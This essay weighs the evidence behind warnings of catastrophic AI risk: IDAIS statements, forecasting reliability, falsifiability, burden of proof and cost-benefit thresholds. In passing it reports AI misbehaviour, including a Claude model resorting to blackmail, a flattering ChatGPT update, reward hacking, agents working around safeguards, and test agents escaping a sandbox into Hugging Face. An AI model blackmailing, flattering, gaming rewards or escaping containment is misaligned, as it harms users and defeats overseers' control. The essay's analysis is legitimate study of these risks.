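The signatories still wrote of outcomes that advanced AI "could" bring. They wrote "Experts agree" in support of their forecast that AI would surpass human intelligence, but cited no survey. They also wrote that the world needed to "build further scientific consensus on risks and red lines", a candid admission in a consensus statement that the agreement in Beijing was among the people there.

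### From forecasts to claims about existing systems

The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before the World AI Conference there. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Chinese AI safety organization whose head signed the meeting's statement, noted that much of it echoed earlier ones. The signatories again asked for safety assurance from developers and for red lines whose observance others could verify. They also wanted investment in "safe-by-design" AI, meaning systems with safety built in from the start.

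The signatories made a new claim about the present, writing that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". A capability is something a system can do, perhaps only when a tester tells it to, while a propensity is a tendency to do it without being told, which is more worrying. Because the claim is about existing systems, researchers can test it, and the signatories pointed to examples and case studies. This is a better answer to the charge of speculation than anything in the first three statements, but it covers only part of the danger. The signatories were as conditional as before about the larger fear, writing that advanced future systems "may deceive humans and escape our control".

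The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Its statement was about people who use AI to attack others. The full text is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), an announcement by the institute that Zhang founded. The scientists wrote that some systems could finish in hours coding work that would take expert teams weeks, and could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. In biology, they wrote, AI had gone in two years from well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems with experiments.

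The London statement also forecasts that "within the next year", or by about April 2027, criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors "with minimal capacity" will gain some cyberattack abilities previously limited to states. The first three statements gave only the timeframes "soon", "our lifetimes" or "the coming decades", so they could not be proved wrong by any particular year. The new forecast is easier to check, although people could still argue about which abilities count as state-level.

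The signatories wanted developers and governments to agree on levels of cyberattack capability that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. They asked for a "legal compact" rather than voluntary promises alone. Defenders would get early access to the models to fix weaknesses first. Delay matters most for open-weight models because a developer cannot take them back once people have downloaded them. On biology, the signatories called for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, and suggested removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data for open-weight models.

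"We have warned of exactly this dynamic," the signatories wrote, meaning that AI's capabilities were growing faster than the world could prepare for them. They had warned of this in general terms, but the first statement does not mention cyberattacks, and the red line on cyberattacks covers systems that attack autonomously, not criminals who use AI as a tool. Loss of control, which was central in Shanghai, appears in the London text only as one of the risks still ahead. The new focus may have made agreement easier, because Washington and Beijing both want to keep such weapons away from criminals and terrorists.

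The London text also has an error that a reviewer might have caught. In English, the scientists write that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, but the official Chinese translation that Tsinghua AIR published has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Neither version gives a source for the numbers.

### Who signs, and what the statements achieve

The organizers decide whom to invite, and a scientist who thinks the danger is imaginary has little reason to accept. Some organizers also sign the statements. In Venice, the signatories included both founders of the Safe AI Forum, two more of its staff and the president of the Berggruen Institute.

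Some of the signatories are also less disinterested than Gardels suggests. The chief executives of the Chinese AI companies Zhipu AI and RealAI signed in Beijing, as did the head of research at ByteDance, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice. Concordia AI reported that the Shanghai signatories included Dan Hendrycks, who advised Elon Musk's company xAI, and a co-founder of the Chinese startup Stepfun. These companies are competitors, so it would be hard to write a text that served just one of them. But large companies in both countries could benefit from rules that smaller firms can't afford to follow.

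Several signatories have ties to governments. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. An official from Singapore's media and technology regulator signed in Venice. Two signatories in Shanghai worked for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated institute that evaluates AI systems and advises on policy. People in such posts may not be free to contradict official policy, so their signatures are weaker evidence of personal scientific judgment, though stronger evidence that a government will tolerate discussion of the subject, which matters if the aim is cooperation.

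The Chinese government's tolerance of IDAIS doesn't necessarily mean that it is alarmed about AI risk, though. The government also supports CnAISDA, a network of institutions that serves as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that it probably did so mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions, and that the leadership's immediate priority was economic growth through AI. The same could be true of official support for IDAIS.

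A sharper criticism came from Tsinghua, Yao and Zhang's university. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, described experts who sign declarations at one conference after another and then watch countries go back to competing. Dong did not name IDAIS, but wrote this two months after the Shanghai meeting. Dong argues that defining AI risk has become a form of competition. Nuclear weapons have measurable effects such as blast and fallout, but nobody can settle whether AI's greatest risk is mass unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by superintelligent machines, so each party promotes the definition that suits it. On this account, American talk of "existential risks" makes American companies look indispensable, Europe's talk of ethics takes advantage of its experience in regulation, and China calls AI safety a "global public good" to challenge Western dominance.

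The IDAIS texts fit this description in one way, since they contain both the "existential risk" that Dong considers American and the "global public good" that Dong considers Chinese. This might be a diplomatic bargain in which each side got its preferred phrase, or it might be real agreement, since someone who believes that AI could kill everyone has good reason to call protection against it a global public good. The wording alone can't settle which it is, but the more specific passages, such as the ban on self-copying, are harder to explain as a bargain over wording. Dong's argument also does not show that the danger is unreal, and Dong says that technical research and practical safeguards remain essential however people define the risks. Dong recommends that countries try out different forms of governance and learn from each other, because a single consensus is "neither achievable nor necessary".

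IDAIS cannot enforce anything, but its supporters say that governments listen to it. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* quotes Zhang as saying after the Venice meeting that many governments, "including China", had used the statements as a reference for policies and regulations. He named no policy, and he is one of the IDAIS conveners. Hinton met a member of China's Politburo and a vice minister of science around the time of the Shanghai meeting, but Concordia AI could not tell from the official summaries which risks they had discussed. Pugwash could not enforce anything either, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty came in 1963, six years after its first conference.

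There is better evidence of influence on researchers. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe AI risks, with red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers such as cyberattacks, deception and self-copying. An accompanying report evaluated 18 models against them. Scientists from the laboratory had signed the Venice statement, which the framework closely resembles. But the laboratory's director had already proposed both warning lines and red lines at the World AI Conference in July 2024. This was after the Beijing statement but two months before the IDAIS signatories adopted early-warning thresholds in Venice, so the signatories may have taken that idea from the laboratory.

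## The critics' case: publication does not supply evidence

A critic can accept that the *Science* paper has good references and that the IDAIS signatories come from rival countries, and still point out that nobody has observed the danger they describe. Publication can improve an argument and bring it more readers, but the argument is still about future AI systems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, seem to share this view. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in *PNAS*, they cite the *Science* paper as their source for the view that AI could escape human control, and they call that view "largely speculative".

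Narayanan and Kapoor, the two Princeton computer scientists who had criticized FLI's letter in 2023, make the most careful version of the objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They question the grounds for warnings of extinction, not whether a journal has approved them, and they write that nobody should reject a view just because it departs from scientific orthodoxy. If the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, readers would ask for the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ask the same of anyone who gives a probability of extinction from AI. In their view, companies may use such forecasts as they like, but a government that restricts, say, the open release of AI models has to justify this to the people who lose by it.

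### Three possible grounds for a number

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar events in the past. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of a group of comparable drivers, called a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, and it gets harder as events become more unusual. In 2015, a forecaster could have treated Greece's possible exit from the euro as one more failed negotiation, or as one more country leaving an international agreement, even though it looked unique. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters can handle such cases. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but none of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligent system or would lose control of it.

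This also means past data can't reassure anyone. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line through the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But that trend line would only describe current technology, and people are worried about future technology.

The second possible ground is a well-tested theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilization, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and destroy the world's harvests. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain,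 but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind those estimates much weaker than the astronomers', and the estimates don't address loss of control. The *Science* paper cites a theorem about power-seeking, but the theorem can't be used to predict how often the systems that companies actually train will seek power.

That leaves forecasters' judgment. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade each other. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%. A quarter of them put it at 12% or more, and another quarter at 0.25% or less. The skilled forecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. Few people changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found the kind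 of speculation anyone might come up with, such as an AI that accidentally kills everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

The *Science* paper supplies no reference class and only part of a theory. It adds the judgment of 25 more people, most of them eminent, but a critic who distrusts expert judgment on this question has no reason to trust it more when experts publish their agreement in a journal.

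### Why a good record doesn't help

Readers might still be able to judge which forecasters to believe by their records on other questions. A common measure is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

Suppose Ann gives a party a 70% chance of winning an election, Ben gives it 60%, and the party wins. Their log scores are −0.36 and −0.51, so Ann leads by 0.15. Both then estimate the risk of a catastrophe whose true probability is one in a million. Ben gets it right, while Ann says 1%, which is ten thousand times too high. The catastrophe doesn't happen, so Ann gave 99% to the actual outcome and loses only 0.01. She could make this mistake fifteen times and still be ahead because of her slightly better election forecast.

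Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take to expose such an error. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with the probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability, and G does the same except that it never goes below 1%. G is therefore wrong about only one event in a hundred. F scores better on those events by about a hundredth of a point on average, so its overall advantage is about one ten-thousandth of a point. Luck causes much larger differences, and averaging over more forecasts reduces its effect only in proportion to the square root of their number. F and G would therefore each need about 10,000², or a hundred million, forecasts before F could be expected to come out ahead. Under the Brier score, another common measure, they would each need about a trillion.

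These numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough, of which about 1,000 would concern events with a probability below 1%. So the essay goes too far in calling this kind of error "simply empirically undetectable". But the objection still holds for extinction, because forecasters don't have a thousand comparable catastrophes to practice on.

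Hickman (2024), a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to the essay within weeks. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* argues that stating beliefs as probabilities makes forecasters accountable, since others can then track who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI milestones are useful, provided that the milestones are clearly defined and mean something outside a test. A good record on such forecasts would be a reason to trust someone's view of how fast AI is advancing, but not much of a reason to trust their estimate of the chance of extinction, just as skill at predicting elections is little reason to trust someone's predictions about aliens.

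Narayanan and Kapoor also think that published estimates are probably too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then occurs, so unsure forecasters have a reason to raise their estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor don't examine why estimates might be too low, because they hold that anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom has to justify doing so.

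A reader commented under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, then nobody can know that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase x-risk", as the essay asserts. This is a good reply to that assertion, which the essay only promises to argue for later. But the reply gives no reason to think that the danger is real.

### A paper without a number

Much of this criticism does not apply to the *Science* paper, which says that people "may" lose control of AI systems but gives no probability. Narayanan and Kapoor praise CAIS's one-sentence statement as "admirably blunt" for not giving one either, though they strongly disagree with the statement. They also recommend policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. A rule that takes effect only when an AI system shows a dangerous ability nearly fits that description,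 so the two sides are not far apart on such rules.

The lack of a number is less helpful for the paper's more expensive demands. "May" can describe a chance of one in two or one in a billion. If it means only that nobody has shown the outcome to be impossible, it can't justify spending a third of research budgets on safety and ethics. If it means that the chance is large enough to justify that spending, the argument relies on an unstated probability, and readers can't check how it was estimated. The paper's comparison of preparing too late with preparing too early also relies on a probability.

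Another comment on the essay raised a problem with such probabilities, which also affects the *Science* paper. An astronomer can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming nobody tries to deflect them. AI risk has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable if only to sell them. The *Science* paper does describe a baseline of sorts, a world "without sufficient caution", but it doesn't specify how much caution is sufficient. If the catastrophe never comes, the paper's supporters can say that people must have been cautious enough.

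### What would count against the claim

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of making unfalsifiable claims in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Erdil and Besiroglu also wrote the study of image classification behind the *Science* paper's figure for algorithmic progress. All three critics founded Mechanize, an AI company, so they have a stake in whether AI is dangerous, and they open by saying that their own critics think their work will destroy the world.

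Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that also makes predictions about the weaker systems that exist now. They say it would be unreasonable to demand an example of a hostile superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to develop alien motives, but they also say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to the case of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but they argue that nobody should believe this without specific evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares do list cases of bad behavior, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail and a ChatGPT update that made the chatbot extremely flattering. Barnett and colleagues consider these recognizably human failings, and so no evidence of anything alien.

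The *Science* paper does better on this test than the book. Its account of how systems acquire unintended goals doesn't depend on alien motives, and it predicts failures in ordinary systems, including some that researchers had already found. Barnett and colleagues themselves regard flattery and reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well, as among the most plausible future risks because existing systems do these things. The paper's claims about spending and hardware can also be checked. But although the paper asks developers to make falsifiable claims about safety, it doesn't name any result that would count against its own final step, from systems with unintended goals to an irreversible loss of control.

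Confirming the earlier steps would help only to a limited extent. A sceptic who gives each of three early steps an even chance, and the last step a 1% chance if the others come true, would give the whole argument a probability of about 1 in 800. Confirming all three early steps would raise that to 1 in 100, and raising it further would require evidence about the last step.

One reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that some dangerous behavior won't appear until systems are very capable, so its absence today proves little. The reader added that when researchers produce such behavior in experiments, people dismiss the results as artificial. A critic who rejects both the forecasts and the experiments would indeed accept no evidence short of the disaster itself. Still, the reader defended argument as a legitimate kind of support without denying that most of the support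 is argument.

The sceptics have a similar problem. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to keep finding and fixing faults as AI improves, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. But someone who expects this to work only until systems become capable enough to resist correction would have predicted the same history. Only observations of more capable systems can distinguish between the two views.

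In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) used three language models to break down what guests said about AI in 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast into separate premises. They compared 26 arguments that dismissed the risk of extinction with 43 that took it seriously, pair by pair. The two sides disagreed most often about causes, particularly whether advanced AI will do what its designers intend or develop properties that nobody anticipated, and hardly at all about values.

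Yann LeCun was one of the sceptics. The reconstruction of his argument has twelve premises, and the *Science* paper answers some of them. LeCun says that predictions of doom assume a sudden leap to superintelligence, but the paper also describes a gradual loss of control as organizations hand more decisions to machines. He also says that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. The paper's case doesn't depend on such a desire, because it argues that power is useful for almost any goal.

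LeCun's other premises are harder to answer in a journal article. He holds that people can control AI's behavior through design. The paper could cite cases where design had failed, but not show that it would fail in systems nobody had built. LeCun also compares AI to jet engines, which engineers made safe through decades of small improvements, and expects society to improve its safeguards in the same way as AI advances. Nothing published in 2024 could settle whether it will. The paper itself called for better safeguards, so its authors must have thought such improvement was possible.

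Being optimistic does not make LeCun's premises better supported. Truong and colleagues call a premise "factual" if the speaker asserts it as true without giving a reason. "AI behavior can be controlled through design" counts as factual, and so does the opposing claim, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, that controlling a superintelligence is impossible. In their analysis, 47.7% of the premises in arguments that dismissed extinction were factual in this sense, a larger share than on the other side.

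### Expertise and its limits

In September 2026 a young researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. The science writer Philip Ball thought both men were sincere, but he was dismayed that almost nobody asked Hubinger how he had arrived at his number. Ball wrote in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that the number seemed "plucked out of thin air".

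The next month Ball took a different approach, writing in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay for *Prospect*, that the real counter-argument is about framing rather than probabilities. He thinks the AI industry has taught the public to see its engineers as geniuses whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding, so people assume that whoever builds the technology must know what it will do. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the interviewer was too stunned to ask why.

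Hinton co-wrote the *Science* paper, which addresses part of Ball's complaint by giving its reasons and references. But skill at building neural networks isn't skill at predicting how governments and companies will behave, and publication in a journal doesn't change that. Publication might even make the problem worse, since a reader who would ignore a post by a junior employee may defer to *Science*. But Ball's argument is about why people believe the warnings, which could be true even if people believe them for bad reasons.

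Ball also objects to how people describe AI incidents. Earlier in 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a supposedly sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Coxon cited the episode when CNN asked him how AI could lead to extinction. Ball prefers the explanation of computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who said OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the agents a route to the internet, and that its staff could have switched them off at any time. Unless both sides say beforehand what such an incident would show, they can keep disagreeing about whether it was a loss of control or poor security.

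Even if publication settled the matter, it would not obviously favor the critics. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observe that critics had made their case mostly in blogs, interviews and opinion pieces, and that hardly any scholarly work had developed it systematically. Some scholarly work has appeared since, including *AI going rogue*, in which Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) review the unstated assumptions behind claims of existential risk. They argue that speculation gets in the way of regulating the harms AI does now, and they want researchers to focus less on the worst possible outcome and more on how AI fits into society. Their review is also in a journal, so a reader can't choose between the two positions by checking which one has been published.

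### The separate complaint about distraction

When Coxon resigned, critics again argued that warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms. Ball mentioned fraud, deepfakes and child sexual abuse imagery. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) named data centers and AI weapons, and added that technology executives were getting very rich in the meantime.

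Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for FLI, set out this complaint about distraction as a formal argument and found gaps in it. For example, critics say that talk of extinction creates hype and attracts investment to AI companies. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the worry. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. These are fair objections to the critics' reasoning, but a lack of evidence for distraction doesn't show that no distraction occurred.

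Hoes and Gilardi tested part of the idea directly, in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants in the first study then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the second rated how likely such outcomes were and how much they would matter, and those in the third gave all three ratings.

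The headlines about existential threats made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not make people consistently less worried about immediate harms, which participants in every group of the third study rated as more likely than existential ones. In the second study, however, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for testing many hypotheses, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the larger third study found no such drop.

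Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, a more cautious claim than their title makes. Their results count against the idea that frightening headlines crowd out the public's other worries about AI, at least in the minutes after people read them. The critics were mainly worried about regulators and research funders, and the experiments did not measure how either group spent its time or money.

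## A third view: scientific proof is the wrong standard for this risk

A person can agree that warnings of AI catastrophe are speculative and still think governments should not wait for proof. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who takes the danger very seriously, comes close to this position in *Science and speculation* (2026), which compares science to a court. A judge keeps out rumors about where the defendant was, even though they can be informative. Scientists have similarly strict norms, such as reproducing results and submitting papers to peer review. These norms let people with different biases and starting beliefs agree on some facts, but they make science slow. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius made the first estimate of how much human emissions of carbon dioxide would warm the planet. Scientists took about eighty more years to reach anything like a consensus.

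The example of Arrhenius shows that a speculative claim can be right and still not be accepted for most of a century. It does not show how often such claims turn out to be right, because people forget the early warnings that came to nothing. Arrhenius also had a physical theory of how carbon dioxide traps heat, which others could check by measurement. Nobody has a comparable theory of how people would lose control of AI.

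Cotra writes that the norms have "a serious chance of getting us killed", because AI is changing faster than researchers can study it. In 2025, METR published a randomized trial in which AI tools from early that year made software developers slightly slower. When METR tried to study the tools of late 2025, the experiment broke down because developers dropped out or changed what they worked on. They did not want to risk having to do their usual tasks without AI.

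She still defends the norms. She strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger, but she sympathizes with their essay on unreliable probabilities. She thinks that if governments relied less on science, they would probably adopt vaccine bans and other crank policies rather than well-made AI rules. She also expects evidence to arrive faster than it did for climate change, since each new generation of AI gives researchers more to test, and there are already thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards. She thinks scientists "have a shot" at a consensus strong enough to support serious technical standards in time, but she doesn't say how likely that is or what governments should do if the consensus comes too late.

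### Unequal costs of error

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was replying to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price objects that the editors dismissed the danger without the necessary expertise, or anything like the necessary certainty, though he does not claim that they were wrong about AI.

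Price takes an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency-room staff treat many people who turn out to be fine as possible heart attack patients, because sending home one real case would be much worse. Courts do the opposite, demanding strong proof and acquitting some guilty people because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake. This matters for Cotra's comparison, because the same reasoning supports a lower standard of proof where missing a danger is the worse mistake.

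Price's main historical case is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets had warned that the cold could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials reacted with disdain, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation as a benchmark, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. He calls this a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from a technology that could cause human extinction.

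Price concedes that the shuttle engineers had designed the part they were worried about. No AI researcher can have that much knowledge of a system that nobody has built. He also considers the objection that his principle would let anyone block anything by claiming it might cause a large enough disaster. He answers that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But Narayanan and Kapoor regard those probabilities as guesses, so this answer will persuade only people who already trust the experts.

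Price argues that the unequal stakes put more of the burden of proof on those who want to set the danger aside. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, places the burden on developers, who should have to show that their AI is safe, as the maker of any other product does. He admits that this is "a very high standard to meet" and compares it to proving that a particular pit bull is safe to everyone. If no developer can meet the standard, it amounts to a ban. The safety cases in the *Science* paper are less demanding, since a developer has to show only that the risks are within acceptable limits. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports from US states, describes another version, in which a technology's promoters must produce evidence that its benefits justify its spread.

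Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, because they think a liberal state should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Both rules have precedents. A company must show that a new drug is safe before selling it, but nobody needs permission to publish ordinary software. Choosing between the rules for AI requires estimating how bad each kind of mistake would be.

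### How likely does a danger have to be?

Suppose that a catastrophe would cause a loss *L* and has a probability *p*. A safety measure costs *C* and removes a fraction *e* of the expected loss. The measure saves *p* × *e* × *L* on average, so it is worth taking when

p > C / (e × L).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the loss would be $1,000 trillion, somewhat less than ten years of the world's economic output, and that each measure removes 1% of the expected loss.

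| Cost of the measure | Probability above which it pays |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.1% |
| $100 billion | 1% |
| $1 trillion | 10% |

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among skilled forecasters and 3% among AI experts. On these figures, both groups should support the $10 billion measure, and neither should support the $1 trillion one. They would disagree only about the $100 billion measure.

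Waiting for proof means setting the threshold near 100%. Under the formula, that makes sense only if the measure costs almost as much as the loss it would prevent. People buy fire insurance, for example, without proof that their house will burn down.

But the calculation is less favorable to regulation than it may look. The cost *C* has to include everything people give up, such as earlier access to medicines that slower AI development would delay. The fraction *e* is as uncertain as the probability, and it would be negative if restricting AI development increased the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe. In that case no probability, however high, would justify the restriction. And if *L* is infinite, the calculation becomes Pascal's wager again, because the threshold is zero and any measure with a finite cost seems worthwhile.

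Some supporters of more spending avoid that last problem by counting only people alive today. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments should not base their decisions on the vast number of people who could live in the future, because that reasoning would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

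The Stanford economist Charles Jones made such a calculation for AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the value US agencies put on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per head. He notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States gave up about 4% of its output when faced with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

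In Jones's model, some spending is worthwhile when, approximately,

ξ × T × W > 1.

Here T is the number of years before the danger arrives. W is the expected value, in years of economic output, of the lives saved by eliminating all the removable risk. The effectiveness ξ is the share of this removable risk that spending a full year's output would eliminate. Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, half of it removable, and sets ξ at one half. The product is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output each year. If the risk is 0.1%, the product falls to 0.3 and the best policy is to spend nothing.

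### If the probability is only a guess

By Jones's approximate rule, the break-even point is a risk of about a third of one percent over the decade. The skilled forecasters' estimate of 0.38% covered the whole period to 2100. Spread evenly over those decades, it would be far below the break-even point, and a government that trusted them would have no reason to spend anything. The AI experts' 3%, spread the same way, would be slightly above it. Under this model, whether the government should spend anything therefore depends on which group it believes.

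Narayanan and Kapoor challenge this whole approach in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that multiplying probabilities by losses is a principled way to make decisions. But they write that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would support drastic measures such as stopping AI development. The case for such measures is then only as reliable as the probability estimate, which is a guess.

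Jones tried to allow for the uncertainty by running his model 10 million times with different inputs. Spending at least 1% of output a year was best in 65% of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 33%. But he drew the risk evenly from between 0 and 2%, so the starting risk averaged 1%. Someone who thinks the true figure is one in a million would reject that range, and running the model more times can't settle the disagreement.

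A better reply is to look for measures that do not depend on a precise figure. The $10 billion measure in the table is worth its cost whether the probability is 0.2% or 20%. Its supporters need to show only that the risk isn't below 0.1%, which is much easier than defending an exact estimate. Some measures have benefits even without a catastrophe. Fixing weaknesses in software, for example, protects people from ordinary criminals. Such benefits lower the net cost *C*, and if they exceed what the measure costs, it is worth taking even at a probability of zero. Narayanan and Kapoor favor measures of this kind.

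*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) contrasts "predict-then-act", in which officials rank threats by likelihood and prepare for the top few, with "monitor-and-adapt", in which they watch for changes and adjust. Dutch flood planners and US defense planners already use the second approach. Ranking can miss some threats. Britain's national risk assessment, for example, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with an assessed likelihood below one in 100,000 years, so officials might not plan for a new danger from AI until it was very close.

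Another proposal is to judge plausibility instead of probability. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) recommends that decision-makers weigh how severe a danger is, how plausible it is and what safeguards are available. Plausibility here combines likelihood with a judgment of how good the supporting knowledge is. The paper treats weak evidence as a reason to look for more, through incident reports and independent risk assessments. Judging plausibility avoids false precision but still involves guesswork, since two people can disagree about what is plausible just as they can about a percentage.

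### The debate on evidence-based AI policy

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) named this problem the "evidence dilemma", the choice policymakers face when AI advances faster than evidence about its risks. Measures taken early, on limited evidence, may prove ineffective or unnecessary. Waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, or even make it impossible to reduce the risk if capabilities advance suddenly. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn more strongly about acting too early, saying governments could entrench ineffective measures or adopt harmful ones.

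*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a middle course. It says that we cannot wait for conclusive evidence when the harms are severe, but that precautions based on little evidence are more likely to backfire. It therefore addresses some risks now and defers others until there is more evidence about the relevant capabilities. This is a reasonable research plan, but its weakness as a way to protect the public is that a company decides which of its own risks can wait.

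In the United States, the argument became political in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill on the most advanced AI models. Members of Congress who opposed it wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that such models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science", and asked a group of academics for advice. The resulting paper, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), counts harms that have already happened as evidence, but also historical comparisons, simulations and theoretical prediction. Bommasani and colleagues write that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without seeing one explode.

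That is true of nuclear weapons because physicists have a well-tested theory of what happens inside one. The example shows that a prediction can be good evidence, but it doesn't show that the predictions about loss of control are good evidence. Bommasani and colleagues describe the evidence on loss of control as growing but inconclusive. They therefore mainly recommend ways to learn more: public disclosure by companies, independent testing, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents. In a related article in *Science*, Bommasani and other researchers urged policymakers to help experts form a scientific consensus, according to Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence Based Approach to AI Policy*.

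*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that calls for evidence can also be a way to avoid regulation. It prints a passage from the congressional letter against SB 1047 beside a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper against climate action, and invites readers to guess which is which. It also quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regret his part in the company's campaign and wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

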